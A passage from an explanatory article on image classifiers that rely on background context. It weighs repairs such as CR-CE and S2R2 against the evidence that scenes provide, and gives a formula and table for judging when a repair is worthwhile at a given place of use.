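The gradients help to explain this. If the two cues are independent for each type of car, together they favour the correct class by 19 × 19 = 361 to 1 when both match. The network can reach a probability of 99.7% without using the car, which leaves a gradient proportional to 0.003. If a repair removes the background cue, the cow or sign alone supports only 95%, so this factor rises to 0.05, about 18 times as much. The larger gradient strengthens learning about the car, but also learning from any cue that the repair left in place.

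Worst-group accuracy may therefore stay the same even when a repair has succeeded for one cue. To detect this, a developer can measure accuracy separately on images with only a mismatched background, only a mismatched second object, and both.

### When the scene is useful evidence

People also use the scene to recognise objects, although all these repairs treat a classifier's reliance on it as a fault. Palmer (1975), in *The Effects of Contextual Scenes on the Identification of Objects*, showed people a scene such as a kitchen and then briefly showed them an object. After seeing the kitchen, they identified a loaf of bread more accurately than a mailbox. Oliva and Torralba (2007), in *The Role of Context in Object Recognition*, show that in blurred pictures the same blob looks like a car when it lies along a street and like a pedestrian when it is turned upright.

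The scene is most useful when the object provides little evidence, as the likelihood ratios for cows and camels showed. Consistent with this, CR-CE lowered accuracy on matched images by about 1 point on ImageNet, but it lowered accuracy by 7 points on Hard-ImageNet, where the object fills only 14% of the picture on average. Backgrounds typical of the class also raised accuracy in the experiments with edited images. A classifier that ignored the scene would lose this help even where the scene is a reliable guide.

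Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) try to keep the benefit in *Segment to Recognize Robustly*. Their method, S2R2, separates the object from the background, models each one separately and then combines the predictions. They report high accuracy on familiar data together with robustness to changed backgrounds. In a simplified version, the combined score for a class would be

score = object score + w × background score

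A developer could set w near 1 where the usual link between object and background holds and near 0 where it doesn't. An ordinary network mixes the two sources of evidence, so a developer can't adjust the background's influence as easily. However, S2R2 has to find the object first, which is hardest when the object is small or blurred, and the scene would help most in those same cases.

The case for using context depends on the link between scene and object still holding. Palmer's participants did worst when an object did not belong in the scene but looked like something that did, as a mailbox looks like a loaf of bread. Mistaking a cow on sand for a camel is much the same error. Human vision therefore shows only that using the scene often helps in familiar surroundings. Whether it helps a classifier depends on where people will use the classifier.

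### A test for a particular use

A developer can settle the question for a given classifier by naming the place of use, estimating how often the link holds there, and measuring errors on mismatched images. Suppose a repair costs c points of accuracy on matched images and gains g points on mismatched ones. If a share m of the images at the place of use are matched, and an error on a mismatched image is r times as harmful as one on a matched image, the repair is worthwhile when

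m < rg / (rg + c)

With equally harmful errors (r = 1), the results for CR-CE give these limits:

| Dataset | Cost on matched images | Gain on mismatched images | Repair is better if matched share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, matched training images only | 4.1 points | 40.7 points | 91% |
| ImageNet | 1.1 points | 2.1 points | 66% |

If errors on mismatched ImageNet pictures were ten times as harmful, the limit would rise from 66% to 95%.

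Whether a classifier's reliance on the background is a problem can depend on where it is used. For wildlife cameras, the background may remain a good guide at the sites in the training data but fail at a new site, so the developer should test the classifier on pictures from the new site. The railway classifier that associates people with platforms is also used on open track. Even if 99% of the people in its pictures stand on platforms, average accuracy could be a poor basis for judging it, because missing someone on the track could be much more harmful than missing someone on a platform.

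Estimating m requires pictures from the place of use, not a random split of the training collection. The link can change with the season or when a station is rebuilt, so the estimate needs updating. Mismatched images may be rare enough that the developer has to collect them deliberately. With 400 of them, the margin of error for the classifier's accuracy on them is at most about 5 percentage points.
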